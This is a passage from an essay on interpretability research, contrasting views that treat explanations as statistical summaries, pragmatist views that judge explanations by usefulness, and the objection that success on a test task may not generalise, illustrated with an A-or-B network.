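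Another response is to claim less. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024), Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg argue that explanations are "first of all, statistics of functions". An explanation can summarize a network the way an average summarizes a population, without explaining how it came about. A Shapley value is a sound summary of this kind, but it shouldn't be read as an account of the mechanism, because different mechanisms can give a component the same value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* objects that many claims in interpretability are about mechanisms, such as the claim that a component performs a certain step. Researchers need interventions to support those claims, however carefully they summarize their observations.

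Pragmatists judge explanations by their usefulness. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They see the dispute over directions that work through a dormant pathway similarly. A direction that predicts and controls the output may be good enough for an engineer, even if the network does not normally use it.

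Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over elsewhere. Two explanations that work equally well on the test may fail in different places, and the test cannot show which will fail where it matters. The A-or-B network supports both sides. Either {A} or {B} is enough to predict its output without error, but someone who relies on {A} to switch the output off will find it still on after removing A.
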